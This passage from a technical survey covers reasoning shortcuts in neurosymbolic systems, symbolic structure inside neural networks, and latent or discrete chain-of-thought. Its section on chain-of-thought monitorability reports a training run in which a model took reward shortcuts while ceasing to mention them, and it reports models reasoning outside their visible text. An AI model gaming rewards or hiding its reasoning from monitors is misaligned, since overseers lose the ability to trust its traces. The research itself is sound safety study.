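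Separate processing was not enough when the training data left out some combinations. In one task, the models saw only 16 of the 100 possible pairs of digits, 8 with two even digits and 8 with two odd ones. Since 4 + 8 and 5 + 7 both equal 12, for example, a network can confuse even digits with odd ones and still get every training sum right. In a second task, the models had to calculate the sum and the product of a few pairs of digits. The third used real driving scenes, with 21 concepts and four possible actions.

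The table gives DeepProbLog's F1 scores, which combine the share of detections that are correct with the share of true cases that the system detects. A perfect score is 100. An entropy term adds a reward for using all the concepts about equally often.

| Task | Training signal | Decision score | Concept score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even or odd pairs | Sums only | 85.1 | 0.1 |
| Even or odd pairs | Sums and reconstruction | 79.8 | 0.1 |
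| Even or odd pairs | Sums and concept labels | 84.9 | 0.1 |
| Even or odd pairs | Sums, concept labels and entropy term | 91.9 | 88.0 |
| Even or odd pairs | All of these | 95.4 | 96.2 |
| Sum and product | Sums only | 68.1 | 0.0 |
| Sum and product | Products only | 100.0 | 37.6 |
| Sum and product | Both | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| Driving | Decisions only | 71.4 | 39.4 |
| Driving | Decisions and concept labels | 68.2 | 60.5 |
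| Driving | Decisions, concept labels and entropy term | 68.3 | 61.7 |

The other two systems had an even wider gap on the even and odd pairs. With sums only, Semantic Loss scored 99.3 on decisions and 0.2 on concepts, and Logic Tensor Networks scored 98.1 and 0.3. Someone who looked only at the answers would think both could read digits.

Some of the driving concepts are hard to recognise, and even a network trained only on concept labels scored 60.3 on them. Shortcuts therefore probably account for only about 20 points of DeepProbLog's roughly 60-point shortfall. Their effect was still clear for some actions, where DeepProbLog output the same combination of concepts for all the different situations that called for the action.

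### Removing shortcuts

We can compare the main remedies by how many readings of the driving rule they leave.

| Remedy | Readings left | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27 | Decision labels |
| Concept labels for one kind of stopping scene | 9 | Some annotation |
| Concept labels for two kinds | 3 | More annotation |
| Concept labels for all three kinds | 1 | Annotation of every combination |
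| Reconstruction of the scene from the concepts | 6 | A second network and simple images |
| Training on the emergency rule as well | 4 | Another set of decision labels |
| Separate extraction | 1 | A way to isolate each object |

Concept labels are the most direct remedy, but each added on-off concept doubles the number of combinations, so labelling them all soon becomes impossible. In the driving experiment, labels improved the concepts but lowered performance on decisions by 3.2 points. They didn't help with left turns, because the annotations for the relevant concepts were poor. Another method needs only a handful of labelled examples, or prototypes, for each concept and assigns each new image to the nearest one. In theory this can work as well as full labelling if the network's representations of different concepts form separate clusters. According to Marconato and colleagues, it has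 worked on synthetic images, but neither it nor concept labels removed all shortcuts in the driving task.

Reconstruction trains a second network to recover the input from the concepts, so the first network can't use the same output for two different kinds of scene. It can still swap which output stands for which kind, so 3! = 6 readings remain. On the even and odd pairs, reconstruction alone didn't improve the concepts of any of the three systems. Reconstruction is also difficult to apply to real roads, where the second network would have to redraw a pedestrian against a cluttered background.

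Training on several tasks can be very effective, as the results for sums and products show, but the tasks have to complement each other. The emergency rule leaves four readings because it never requires the network to distinguish a pedestrian at a green light from one at a red light. Adding a third task, predicting whether the light is red, would remove the remaining shortcuts.

People can easily misjudge which training tasks are enough to make a network learn the intended concepts. Suppose the training data contains only 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. Marconato and colleagues say that also training on the products, 20 and 6, leaves only the intended reading of the digits, but a network that swaps 4 and 5 gets the same sum and product. Adding a label for whether the first digit is larger would rule this out.

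Separate extraction needs no concept labels, but it does require knowing which part of the input contains which object. That is easy for two digits side by side, but for road scenes engineers need hand-drawn boxes or another trained detector, which makes its own mistakes.

Experts can also add rules. If the system has a concept for green lights, a rule that a light is never red and green at once would catch a network that outputs "red light" for a pedestrian at a green light. Experts can't add such a rule to arithmetic addition, because any change would make it a different operation. *Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (2026) uses background knowledge about the concepts as a preference during training instead of a strict requirement.

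### Making the network uncertain

When a shortcut can't be removed, the network could at least express uncertainty about the affected concepts. *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference* (2026) argues that a predictor should spread its probability evenly over the concepts that the data can't distinguish. For a scene with only a pedestrian, the predictor would assign a probability of 1/3 each to "pedestrian", "red light" and "both".

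Many systems cannot represent this uncertainty because they treat the concepts as independent. "Pedestrian" is on in two of the three combinations, and so is "red light", so each has a probability of 2/3. If they were independent, the probability that both are off would be 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9, and the car would have an 11% chance of going. Training therefore pushes such a network towards a confident choice, which may be wrong.

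One method, called bears, trains five to ten concept networks and rewards them for disagreeing. If one outputs "red light" for pedestrians and another does the reverse, their average is uncertain about both concepts. If the task leaves only one way to recognise green lights, the networks all have to agree about them. NeSyDM gets a similar effect from a single network, which fills in the concepts step by step so that later ones can depend on earlier ones. In the experiments that Marconato and colleagues review, bears expressed uncertainty about the affected concepts better than other ensemble-like methods, and NeSyDM matched or improved on bears. Neither method removes shortcuts, but annotators can use the uncertainty to decide which concepts to label, and engineers could use it to identify which premises of a proof are in doubt.

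### One correct reading is not always enough

Even if the rules and data allow only the intended reading, training may not find it. Takemura and Inoue (2026), in *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, tested this with handwritten digits from 0 to 4. The training data had only four sums: 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6. Three readings of the digits fit these sums. For example, a network could read 2 as 3, 3 as 2 and 4 as 3. Adding 0 + 2 = 2 leaves only the correct reading of 2, and the other sums then determine 3 and 4.

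Their method writes the logical rules as a matrix. Each statement about the images, such as "the first is a 2 and the second is a 3", gets a number between 0 and 1, and matrix multiplication calculates which rules apply. A penalty rises when the outputs break a rule, and training pushes it back to zero by changing the outputs responsible. They compared this method with other systems, including NeurASP, which uses a logic solver during training. The table shows the percentage of digits that each system recognised.

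| Sums in training | Matrix method | NeurASP with digit pairs listed | NeurASP with ordinary addition | DeepProbLog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original four | 41.1 | 41.1 | 41.0 | 0.2 |
| Also 0 + 2 | 68.3 | 97.4 | 41.1 | 0.2 |
| Also 0 + 2 and 0 + 3 | 80.1 | 91.7 | 91.5 | 0.2 |
| Also 0 + 2 and 0 + 4 | 81.8 | 99.4 | 99.4 | 0.2 |
| Also 0 + 2, 0 + 3 and 0 + 4 | 99.5 | 99.3 | 99.5 | 0.2 |

About 41% of the test digits are zeros and ones, so the systems with that score had probably learned only those two digits. From the second row on, only the intended reading fits the sums, but most of the systems needed more examples to learn it, and DeepProbLog never did.

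The form of the rules also matters. In the matrix method and the first version of NeurASP, the rules list digit pairs, so the rule for 5 includes the pair 2 and 3. This comes close to labelling the concepts, which may explain why NeurASP did so much better in the second row with listed pairs than with ordinary addition.

Takemura and Inoue also studied a shortcut in which a network satisfies a rule by never triggering it. They removed all labelled 6s from the training data and added the rule that if an image looks like a 9 when turned upside down, it is a 6. Semantic Loss learned never to classify the rotated 6s as 9s, so it satisfied the rule every time but recognised none of the 6s. The matrix method recognised 92.3% of them, and a system called DeepStochLog 97.7%. The specification "if there is a pedestrian, stop" has the same weakness, because a detector that never outputs "pedestrian"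 always satisfies it.

Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026) discuss an even simpler case in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*. A network sees three images of digits and is trained only on the rule that the first two digits must add up to the third. It can satisfy the rule by reading every image as 0, since 0 + 0 = 0. They conclude that a guarantee is meaningful only if the specification captures what people want and the network connects its symbols to the right concepts. They review several ways to bring the network's concepts closer to people's, such as labelling concepts and letting users correct them, but say that each solves only part of the problem.

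### When training also learns the rules

People supplied correct rules to all of these systems. A network with a learned codebook has to learn both what its codes mean and how to combine them, so it can reach the right decisions with wrong concepts, wrong rules or both. Marconato and colleagues call these cases joint reasoning shortcuts. Some are harmless, as when a network swaps the names of two concepts throughout and adjusts its rules to match. But there can be far more possible joint shortcuts than ordinary ones, and even accurate concept labels don't guarantee that the network learns the right rules.

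The company Guide Labs has tried concept supervision on a much larger scale. In *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025) describe a language model with a layer of concepts just before its output. The model calculates how strongly each concept is present, then replaces its hidden state with a weighted sum of concept vectors and predicts the next word from that sum alone. Because this last step is linear, each concept's contribution to a word's score can be calculated exactly. They report that the extra layer reduces performance by a small amount that stays roughly constant as models grow, and that larger models detect the labelled concepts about as well as smaller ones.

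The main body of the model is an ordinary transformer, which calculates a continuous strength for each concept. Each label applies to a whole passage, so the label "apology" doesn't specify which words should activate that concept. The model also has many more unlabelled concepts than labelled ones, and they are trained to represent whatever the labelled ones leave out. A prediction may therefore depend mostly on concepts that nobody has named.

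## Symbolic structure in networks that were never discretised

If ordinary networks already built their internal states from reusable parts, a verifier might not need to force symbols on them. The oldest test for such parts is whether a network can handle new combinations of familiar things. More recently, researchers have tried to write the structure of a network's hidden states as an equation.

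### Learning a small language from examples

In 2023, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni trained a standard transformer on many tiny invented languages whose nonsense words translate into coloured dots. One word might stand for a red dot, and another might mean that whatever precedes it should appear three times. For each language, the network saw some translated examples and had to translate new phrases. The meanings changed between languages, so memorising them didn't help. According to *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026), the network matched human accuracy on new tasks and made similar kinds of mistakes. Lake and Baroni presented this result as an answer to Fodor and Pylyshyn.

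Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025) rejected that conclusion in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*. Each language has three rules for combining words, and the 200 validation languages were supposed to combine familiar rules in new ways. But 179 of them used three rules that already occurred together in the 100,000 training languages, if we ignore which nonsense word stands for which rule. The network could have memorised these sets of rules and used the examples only to match words to rules.

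Woydt and colleagues also ran the trained network ten times on every test question. In the three languages where it did worst, it got 41%, 52% and 54% of the answers right. These are the extremes, so they are a poor guide to typical accuracy. In the worst language, "fep" doubles what comes before it and "gazzer" triples it. The only example with "fep" also contains "gazzer", and the network often tripled where it should have doubled. In another language, it usually grouped the words of a question in the same unintended way. But it gave different kinds of answers to some questions that differed only in their colours, which would not happen if it were applying a rule based on form.

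Millière and Buckner say that the dispute depends on whether the goal is to model an ideal symbol system or people's less systematic performance. Human-like mistakes count in favour of a psychological model, but they don't help anyone prove that a network follows a rule.

### What behaviour leaves open

Failures on tests can mislead as well as successes. Millière and Buckner describe tests in which standard transformers put familiar words into familiar sentence patterns almost perfectly but nearly always failed on new patterns, such as more deeply nested phrases. Later researchers traced some of these failures to quirks in how the tests encoded answers. When they removed the quirks, the transformers did much better.

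*From Frege to ChatGPT* (Russin, Williams and colleagues, 2024) discusses a thought experiment by the philosopher Gareth Evans that shows why behaviour is hard to interpret. A language has ten names and ten predicates, which make 100 sentences. One speaker knows what the 20 words mean and how to combine them, while another has memorised the meanings of all 100 sentences. Both understand the same sentences. Evans suggested teaching each speaker one sentence with a new name and checking whether they understand that name with the other nine predicates.

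It is hard to be sure that a combination is new to a language model, because the training text contains trillions of words. A model that passes the test could also still fail on combinations nobody tried. Researchers have therefore looked inside the models. Millière and Buckner cite work showing that language models use abstract tags to keep track of which things belong together. For example, a model that reads about Alice in Paris and Bob in Rome could add one tag to its vectors for Alice and Paris, and another to those for Bob and Rome. Millière and Buckner say it is still debated whether such mechanisms amount to a Classical architecture.

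### Replacing an encoder with an equation

In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos, Smolensky and colleagues (2026) tested the more general hypothesis that ordinary networks learn to represent structure with tensor products without being designed to.

Their first example was a recurrent network that reverses lists of up to six letters. An encoder turns a list such as Q M Z into a single vector of 64 numbers, and a decoder produces Z M Q from that vector alone. They trained ten copies, and none made a mistake on the test lists.

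They then fitted an equation to each encoder, consisting of Smolensky's sum of tensor products, with letters as the fillers, followed by a linear map. Training adjusted the letter vectors, the role vectors and the map to bring the equation's output as close as possible to the encoder's. Finally, the researchers gave the equation's output to the original decoder in place of the encoder's. If the decoder still produced Z M Q, the equation had captured the information the decoder uses.

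The result depends on what counts as a role:

| Roles | Role of M in the list Q M Z C | Result for reversal |
|---|---|---|
| Position from the left | Second | Poor |
| Position from the right | Third from the end | Nearly as good as using both positions |
| Both positions | Second, and third from the end | At least 99.98% of lists correct in all ten copies |
| Neighbouring letters | Between Q and Z | Worse than using both positions |
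| Same role for every letter | Present | Poor |

Counting from the right suits reversal because the last letter has to come out first. The scheme with both positions has only 21 roles, while the one based on neighbours has 729, so having more parameters doesn't explain the former's success. McCoy and colleagues repeated the test with four network designs and three tasks: copying a list, reversing it and taking letters alternately from its two ends. With both positions as roles, average accuracy was above 99% in eleven of the twelve cases and 97.3% in the other. When they trained networks to sort letters alphabetically, so that the original order didn't matter, even the scheme with a single role worked fairly well.

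These failures matter because very flexible maps can match almost any algorithm to almost any network. The equation here is much more constrained. If the roles are positions from the left, for instance, its vectors must satisfy

$$v(\text{QMZ}) - v(\text{QS}) + v(\text{VS}) = v(\text{VMZ}),$$

because the Q and the S cancel out. An arbitrary encoder has no reason to obey this rule.

However, a good fit doesn't identify the network's exact roles. An equation with both positions can ignore one and still imitate a network that uses only the other. McCoy and colleagues did not try to reduce their equations to the minimum.

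### Sentences, sums and programs in language models

A language model has a vector for every token at every layer, so it is less obvious which vector should represent a sentence. McCoy and colleagues chose the vector at the full stop, because that is the first token at which the model has processed the whole sentence. They trained a separate decoder to reconstruct sentences from this vector in seven language models, including versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen. The decoder reconstructed simple sentences, such as "The spy helped the poet", perfectly from both the models' own vectors and the vectors given by the equation.

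For more complex sentences, the decoder did better with the equation's vectors than with the model's own. In the middle layer of GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, it reconstructed 96% of sentences from the equation's vectors and 71% from the model's. McCoy and colleagues conclude that the model has a symbolic structure but implements it imperfectly, while the equation provides a clean version. The equation's vectors may also work better because the equation is given the actual words of the sentence, so it can restore information that the model's vector has lost.

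The separate decoder's results do not show whether the language model itself uses this structure. To test this, McCoy and colleagues gave GPT-OSS six tasks: arithmetic, syllogisms, predicting the output of short Python programs, and three kinds of sentence rewriting. They replaced the model's vectors in all 25 layers for every token that varied between problems, then let it write the answer. With roles designed for each task, accuracy fell by at most about 2.4 percentage points.

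In these experiments, each token's vector also contains the earlier tokens. In "The spy helped the poet", the vector for "poet" includes "spy" in a role that combines the positions of both words, the subject noun as seen from the object noun. The researchers wrote a parser for each task to assign these roles. The equation therefore replaces the model's processing of the problem only with help from that parser, which does part of the processing itself when it finds the subject of a sentence.

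The equation doesn't do the reasoning either, because it adds a separate term for each symbol. In 7 + −6 × 3, no term depends on both the 6 and the 3, so GPT-OSS still has to multiply them when it writes the answer.

### Moving "clever" to another noun

If a vector is a sum of role-filler pairs, an experimenter should be able to change one pair without changing the others. To turn the list Q M Z into Q M U, McCoy and colleagues subtracted the equation's term for Z in third place from the network's own vector and added the term for U in third place. This changed every number in the vector slightly, and the small networks then almost always behaved as if they had received the new list.

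The same method can change a word's role. For the sentence "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", the researchers subtract the terms for "clever" as an adjective of the subject and add the terms for it as an adjective of the object. The network then responds as if the sentence were "the doctor helped the clever lawyer". In arithmetic, replacing the 3 in −2 + 3 × −4 with an 8 should change the answer from −14 to −34, and edits of this type worked 97.8% of the time. Across 31 types of edit in GPT-OSS, the average success rate was 90.3%.

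Editing a word's vector was usually enough to replace that word. Moving a word to another role worked much less well unless the researchers also edited other tokens' vectors. Information about structure is therefore spread across the sentence, and no single location holds the complete list of roles.

McCoy and colleagues also tested whether these edits only change a word's position in the sequence. In both "The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian" and "The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian", moving "popular" to "librarian" shifts it from fifth to eighth place, but the grammatical change differs. Each edit worked on its own sentence and failed on the other, as expected if the model tracks grammar. For some sentences with relative clauses, however, edits meant for the other sentence still worked 39% and 61% of the time. In those cases, the role probably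 mixes grammar with word order.

*A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (Zhang and McCoy, 2026) shows that the same structure accounts for several older findings. For example, a linear probe that reads the subject of a sentence from a vector does the same job as Smolensky's unbinding. Zhang and McCoy built such probes directly from a fitted equation, and these performed about as well as trained probes.

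### Pairs the equation had never encountered

An equation with enough dimensions could fit well without representing roles and fillers separately. It can learn an unrelated vector for every pair, like the scheme with one code for John as agent and another for John as patient. To test for this, McCoy and colleagues left some pairs, such as the letter C in third place, out of the equation's training data.

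If the network stored each pair as an atomic unit, the equation could do no better than chance at placing the letters from the missing pairs. With three missing pairs, there are six possible arrangements, so it would be right one time in six. In almost all cases, the equations did much better than chance when several pairs were missing. The exceptions were arithmetic in GPT-OSS and one type of small transformer.

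The equation sometimes succeeded only with a penalty for using more dimensions than it needed. In tests on three of the language models, the penalty raised accuracy on new combinations from zero to between 86% and 90%. The penalty affects only the equation, so it couldn't have worked unless the models' vectors already had a regular structure.

However, the researchers withheld these pairs only from the equation. The networks had been trained on them, so the experiment doesn't show that a network can handle a combination that was absent from its training. McCoy and colleagues acknowledge that networks often can't. In one earlier study, networks trained on sentences with "hedgehog" only as a subject often made mistakes when it was an object. The researchers suggest that training may arrange the familiar combinations neatly without producing a rule that extends to new ones. A verifier who found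 tidy role-filler structure in common sentences could not assume that rare sentences have it too.

### Why a close fit is not a proof

An equation that reproduces a network's behaviour on 99.98% of 5,000 test lists, or all but one, is an excellent explanation of the network. It also predicts the effects of edits, and it fails when the roles are wrong. But it doesn't prove how the network behaves on every list. At the same failure rate, it would be wrong on about 64,000 of the roughly 321 million possible lists of one to six letters, and nothing in the equation identifies which ones.

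A proof would have to bound the difference between the equation's vector and the network's for every input, then show that a difference of that size cannot change the decoder's output. The measured differences are not small. Zhang and McCoy fitted equations to networks that copy or reverse sequences of numbers. The equations gave the right output 99.97% of the time but explained only 94% of the variation in the networks' vectors. Their equations for the vectors at full stops in three language models explained somewhat over 60%. The unexplained remainder may be harmless, but unless that can be proved, the bound must allow for the worst case. Small errors ruined some of the bounds Gross and colleagues tried to prove for this reason.

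An engineer could avoid part of this problem by replacing the encoder with the equation, as Carr and colleagues replaced the original network with their extracted controllers. Any claim about the encoding would then hold exactly. But the decoder would still be an ordinary network. McCoy and colleagues say they describe the structure of representations, not how networks produce them, and they leave it to future work to explain how later parts of a network use the representations.

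The choice of tasks also limits how far the results apply to advanced models. A short symbolic program could solve each task perfectly, and the researchers knew each task well enough to supply the roles. Nobody could write such a program for most uses of natural language, or list the roles for a model that is planning a project or judging whether a request is harmful. An earlier version of the method learned its own roles, but it was applied to a small recurrent network on an artificial task.

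### What discreteness could still add

In *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks*, Smolensky, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) built a transformer that processes symbols exactly. They wrote a language for programs made of rules such as "if these variables have these values, write this value there", and compilers that turn the programs into a network's weights. One program fills in templates. Given a single example that turns "the program was translated by a compiler" into "translated (a compiler, the program)", the network can convert "my big dog was chased by a small black cat" in the same way. It can also convert strings of meaningless symbols.

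In principle, these networks can carry out any computation, and their designers know what every connection does. But the networks use discrete attention, unlike ordinary transformers, and run programs written by people. Smolensky and colleagues leave open whether trained language models work this way, and offer the design as a source of hypotheses to test.

These findings weaken the argument that networks need discrete states to have parts. Tamkin and colleagues found atomic codes for the states of their machine. GPT-OSS has no codebook, yet its vectors are closer to Smolensky's roles and fillers than those codes are. Discreteness could still make the parts exact, because rounding to the nearest code removes small errors.

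If a network already has roles and fillers, rounding each filler separately requires a much smaller codebook than rounding the whole vector. For lists of six letters, a single codebook would need an entry for every combination, as atomic codes for whole sentences do, which comes to about 309 million entries, whereas a codebook for the letter in each position would need only 26. McCoy and colleagues did not try rounding each filler. Doing so would require knowing the roles in advance, and it could not recover a word that the vector had already lost.

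Rounding a network's values to exact symbols may also remove some of what makes language models useful. McCoy and colleagues suggest that a network's departures from exact symbols may be more than noise, because much of natural language is a matter of degree and continuous values can combine rules with statistical judgement. If they are right, the loss would probably be greatest on the open-ended tasks for which nobody can write a specification.

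## Reasoning in discrete tokens and in formal proofs

Language models already convert their internal state into a discrete symbol each time they write a token. After each pass through its layers, a model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, picks one and reads it back in as its next input. A chain of thought, the intermediate text a model generates before its answer, is therefore a sequence of discrete symbols. Most of these symbols are ordinary words or pieces of words, so people can read them without working out what each one stands for.

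### What a written trace leaves out

One token from a vocabulary of 100,000 conveys at most about 17 bits, while the hidden state behind that choice contains thousands of numbers. The model can still use information that the token leaves out, because attention gives later tokens access to the continuous vectors computed at earlier ones. Suppose someone asks a model whether 391 is prime, and the model computes the factors 17 and 23 while processing the question. It can write "Let me start with the small factors" and still use the 17 from its vectors when it answers.

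An ordinary transformer computes all its internal vectors from the question and the tokens so far, so anyone with the text and the weights can recompute them. The text works like the state of a Moore machine, since the probabilities for the next token depend only on it. But there are $10^{5000}$ possible texts of 1,000 tokens, and the rule for moving from one text to the next is the whole network. An inspector who wants to know why the model wrote a certain word therefore still has to study continuous vectors.

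There is still some reason to expect hard reasoning to show up in the text. If layer 20 computes a result, only higher layers can use it, even at later tokens. To use the result in an early layer, the model has to write text that depends on it. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (Dilgren and Wiegreffe, 2026) cites theoretical work showing that reasoning tokens let models solve harder classes of problems. But the model doesn't have to write the result in plain words, and steps that fit within a single forward pass don't have to appear at all.

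Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, recommended monitoring these traces for signs that a model intends to misbehave. They warned that monitoring would miss some misbehaviour and that the opportunity to monitor might be fragile. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) supports the second warning. It found that better base models and some architecture changes improved models' ability to reason without writing anything down, and that reinforcement learning (training by reward) and model-generated data could increase their control over what they write. Both abilities are imperfect proxies for how hard a model is to monitor, but OpenAI expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their text.

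A model's architecture determines how much computation it can do between one token and the next. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays a report that OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth". In published versions of this technique, a model runs the same layers several times before writing a token, so it can take more steps without writing them down. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) reports that safety researchers think Astra reasons less in visible text.

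### When training changes what the words reveal

Training can also change how much a trace reveals without changing its vocabulary. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for shortcuts (ways of earning the reward without doing the task as intended) was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The run was small and not part of any production model.

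Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that words about shortcuts became 61% less frequent during training, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a similar run without the penalty on the written reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the change.

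Suppose the model took 1,000 shortcuts at the start of training and didn't mention 112 of them. If the 26% rise applies to shortcuts as a whole, it took 1,260 at the end and didn't mention about 459. A monitor that counted suspicious words would have shown a large improvement while unmentioned shortcuts roughly quadrupled. The trace was still useful at the end, since the model mentioned nearly two-thirds of its shortcuts. But a proof that relied on the absence of suspicious words would have depended on a link between words and actions that training had weakened.

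### Two learned vocabularies

Written reasoning is also slow and takes a lot of compute, so some researchers have trained models to reason in a shorter code of their own. In *Thinking Without Words*, Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo (2026) call their method Abstract Chain-of-Thought. They added 64 initially meaningless tokens to a language model's vocabulary and let the model write a sequence of up to 128 of them before its response.

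Training starts with questions that have written solutions. The researchers put a random sequence of new tokens between each solution and its answer, then restrict attention so that the answer can use the solution only through these tokens. Next, the model generates sequences from the question alone and learns to continue from them to the correct answer. The researchers repeat this process three times, replacing the random sequences with ones the model generates, and finish with reinforcement learning.

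In the first round, the tokens are chosen at random, so the choice carries no information about the solution. Any information from the solution that reaches the answer must pass through the continuous vectors at those positions. The method therefore begins by training the model to use the new tokens to carry continuous information, and nothing later prevents it from continuing.

In *Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?*, Chang, Liu and colleagues (2026) instead built the codes from written reasoning, using a method called Discrete Latent Reasoning. They turned each written solution into an image of a page, compressed the image with a network designed for reading documents, and replaced each resulting vector with the nearest of 10,000 codes. They trained a decoder to reconstruct the text from the codes. They then added the codes to a language model's vocabulary and trained the model to write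 a few of them before its answer.

The table compares both methods with models trained on written solutions and models trained only on answers. Ramji and colleagues' results are for Qwen3-8B, an open language model, and Chang and colleagues' are for models of similar or smaller size from the same family.

| Method and test | Accuracy, answers only | Accuracy, written reasoning | Accuracy, learned tokens | Tokens, written reasoning | Tokens, learned tokens |
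|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract, MATH-500 (mathematics) | 85.8% | 92.6% | 90.8% | 1,671 | 144 |
| Abstract, GPQA-Diamond (science) | 39.4% | 51.5% | 50.5% | 1,382 | 174 |
| Abstract, AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 18.9% | 25.6% | 24.4% | 9,343 | 3,438 |
| Discrete Latent, GSM8K-Aug (school word problems) | 27.4% | 83.1% | 62.2% | 120 | 6.5 |
| Discrete Latent, GSM-Hard (harder word problems) | 9.2% | 52.3% | 19.3% | 189 | 7 |
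| Discrete Latent, MATH-500 | 33.5% | 69.4% | 54.0% | 311 | 29.5 |

Abstract Chain-of-Thought nearly matches the accuracy of written reasoning, but its token counts include the response. The model can write at most 128 abstract tokens, so it must have written over 3,300 ordinary tokens per question on AIME, and it could have used those to continue reasoning in words. Discrete Latent Reasoning has much shorter traces and usually loses much more accuracy, though on MultiArith, the easiest test, it scored 97.8% against 98.5% for written reasoning. Its final training stage used reinforcement learning, which the written-reasoning models did not receive, so the comparison may understate the loss.

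### What the new tokens mean

Ramji and colleagues found that the model used a few of the 64 tokens very often and most of them rarely, as people do with words. These frequencies don't show what any token means. When the researchers shuffled the tokens within each trace, accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 90.6% to 82.8%, which they call "compelling evidence of learned compositional behavior".

Sensitivity to order is weaker evidence than that. In the scrambled code from the communication games, 21 meant a red square and 12 meant a red triangle, so order mattered, but neither symbol alone identified a colour or a shape. A better test would replace one token and check whether one step of the solution changes in the same way across many problems.

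The researchers also report that the differences between their training stages were similar for every vocabulary size from 1 to 512 tokens. With a one-token vocabulary, traces can differ only in length, so any benefit must come from the length or from the continuous vectors. Adding identical filler tokens through ordinary fine-tuning did not help (78.6%, against 82.4% for the original model), so extra positions are not enough without suitable training.

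Chang and colleagues can translate their codes into text with the decoder. In one problem, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the task is to find the total distance. The decoder produced the correct calculation, 3 × 60 = 180 and 180 × 3 = 540, but wrote "miles" instead of metres. In a problem about Eliza's overtime pay, it got the arithmetic right but changed her name to Ethan.

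Chang and colleagues consider these errors minor, which is true for the arithmetic. But the errors show that the decoder fills gaps with plausible text, which would matter to someone checking whether a model had considered a particular person or risk. The decoder is also a separate network, and the language model doesn't use its output to answer. Like the result of a probe, a decoded trace therefore shows what information the codes contain, but not how the model uses it.

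During reinforcement learning, a second language model reads the decoded text and tries to answer the question, and a correct answer earns a reward. This raised one model's accuracy on GSM8K-Aug from 59.6% to 63.3%. The reward should encourage codes that decode into useful reasoning, but the second model also receives the original question and may solve it even if the trace is poor.

### A fair comparison with continuous reasoning

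Other models reason without any discrete tokens. In Coconut, the model feeds its last hidden state back in as the next input, without choosing a word. A related method, CODI, trains the model to match the hidden state it would have had after written reasoning. If discreteness made reasoning readable, these continuous traces should be much harder to interpret.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe tested this on small models with up to 1 billion parameters, which reasoned in six continuous vectors. They compared each vector with the model's vocabulary and listed the ten closest tokens. In one problem, the model had to calculate how long Carmen spent on three crosswords at 10 minutes each and eight sudokus at 5 minutes each. The closest tokens included 30, then 40, then 70, which are the two subtotals and the answer.

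Depending on the model, an automatic search found a complete correct solution in the vectors for 65% to 93% of the problems the model got right, allowing for numbers taken from the question. It found one for 24% to 36% of the problems the model got wrong. It found solutions to unrelated problems only 2% to 8% of the time, even when it could choose the best of five, so the lists were not so long that any solution would match.

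Dilgren and Wiegreffe then looked for steps without using a known solution, and tested each one by changing a number in the question. If a vector holds 10 × 3 = 30, changing three crosswords to four should change it to 40. They ran three such checks per step. In the most readable model, they found a trace for 93% of correct answers when at least one check per step had to succeed, and for 67% when all three had to. They don't claim that the model uses the decoded steps to reach its answer. The models had been trained on written solutions, which may be why their vectors resemble written steps.

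Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, reached a much less favourable conclusion about Coconut. They replaced a model's reasoning on one multiple-choice question with the reasoning it had produced for another. If the answer depends on the reasoning, accuracy should fall.

| Model | Written reasoning, before and after swap | Continuous reasoning, before and after swap |
|---|---|---|
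| LLaMA 3 8B | 62.8% → 43.4% | 60.9% → 61.0% |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 75.2% → 25.3% | 39.7% → 40.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 75.2% → 37.3% | 71.3% → 69.9% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 70.5% → 23.7% | 74.4% → 71.0% |

The continuous vectors had little effect on the answers, and Zhang, Tang and colleagues describe them as placeholders. Written reasoning clearly influenced the answers, but this does not show that it contained everything the model relied on.

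The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Zhang, Tang and colleagues trained their models on PrOntoQA, a set of logic puzzles. Dilgren and Wiegreffe found that Coconut and CODI gave almost the same answers on those puzzles without their reasoning vectors. On arithmetic, where the vectors did affect the answers, they were often readable. If a model can solve its training tasks in a single pass, training does little to make it store useful information in its reasoning, whether continuous or discrete.

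Chang and colleagues argue that continuous traces are unstable because they lack discrete anchors. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) partly confirmed this in *Structural Process Supervision for Latent Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, where they found that the vectors often became near-copies of one another, for example by alternating between two groups. But they reduced this problem without making the vectors discrete. During training, they compared both the vectors and the written steps with a shared set of learned reference points, which they removed afterwards. A 1-billion-parameter Llama model trained this way got 56.6% of GSM8K-Aug right, against 63.0% with written reasoning.

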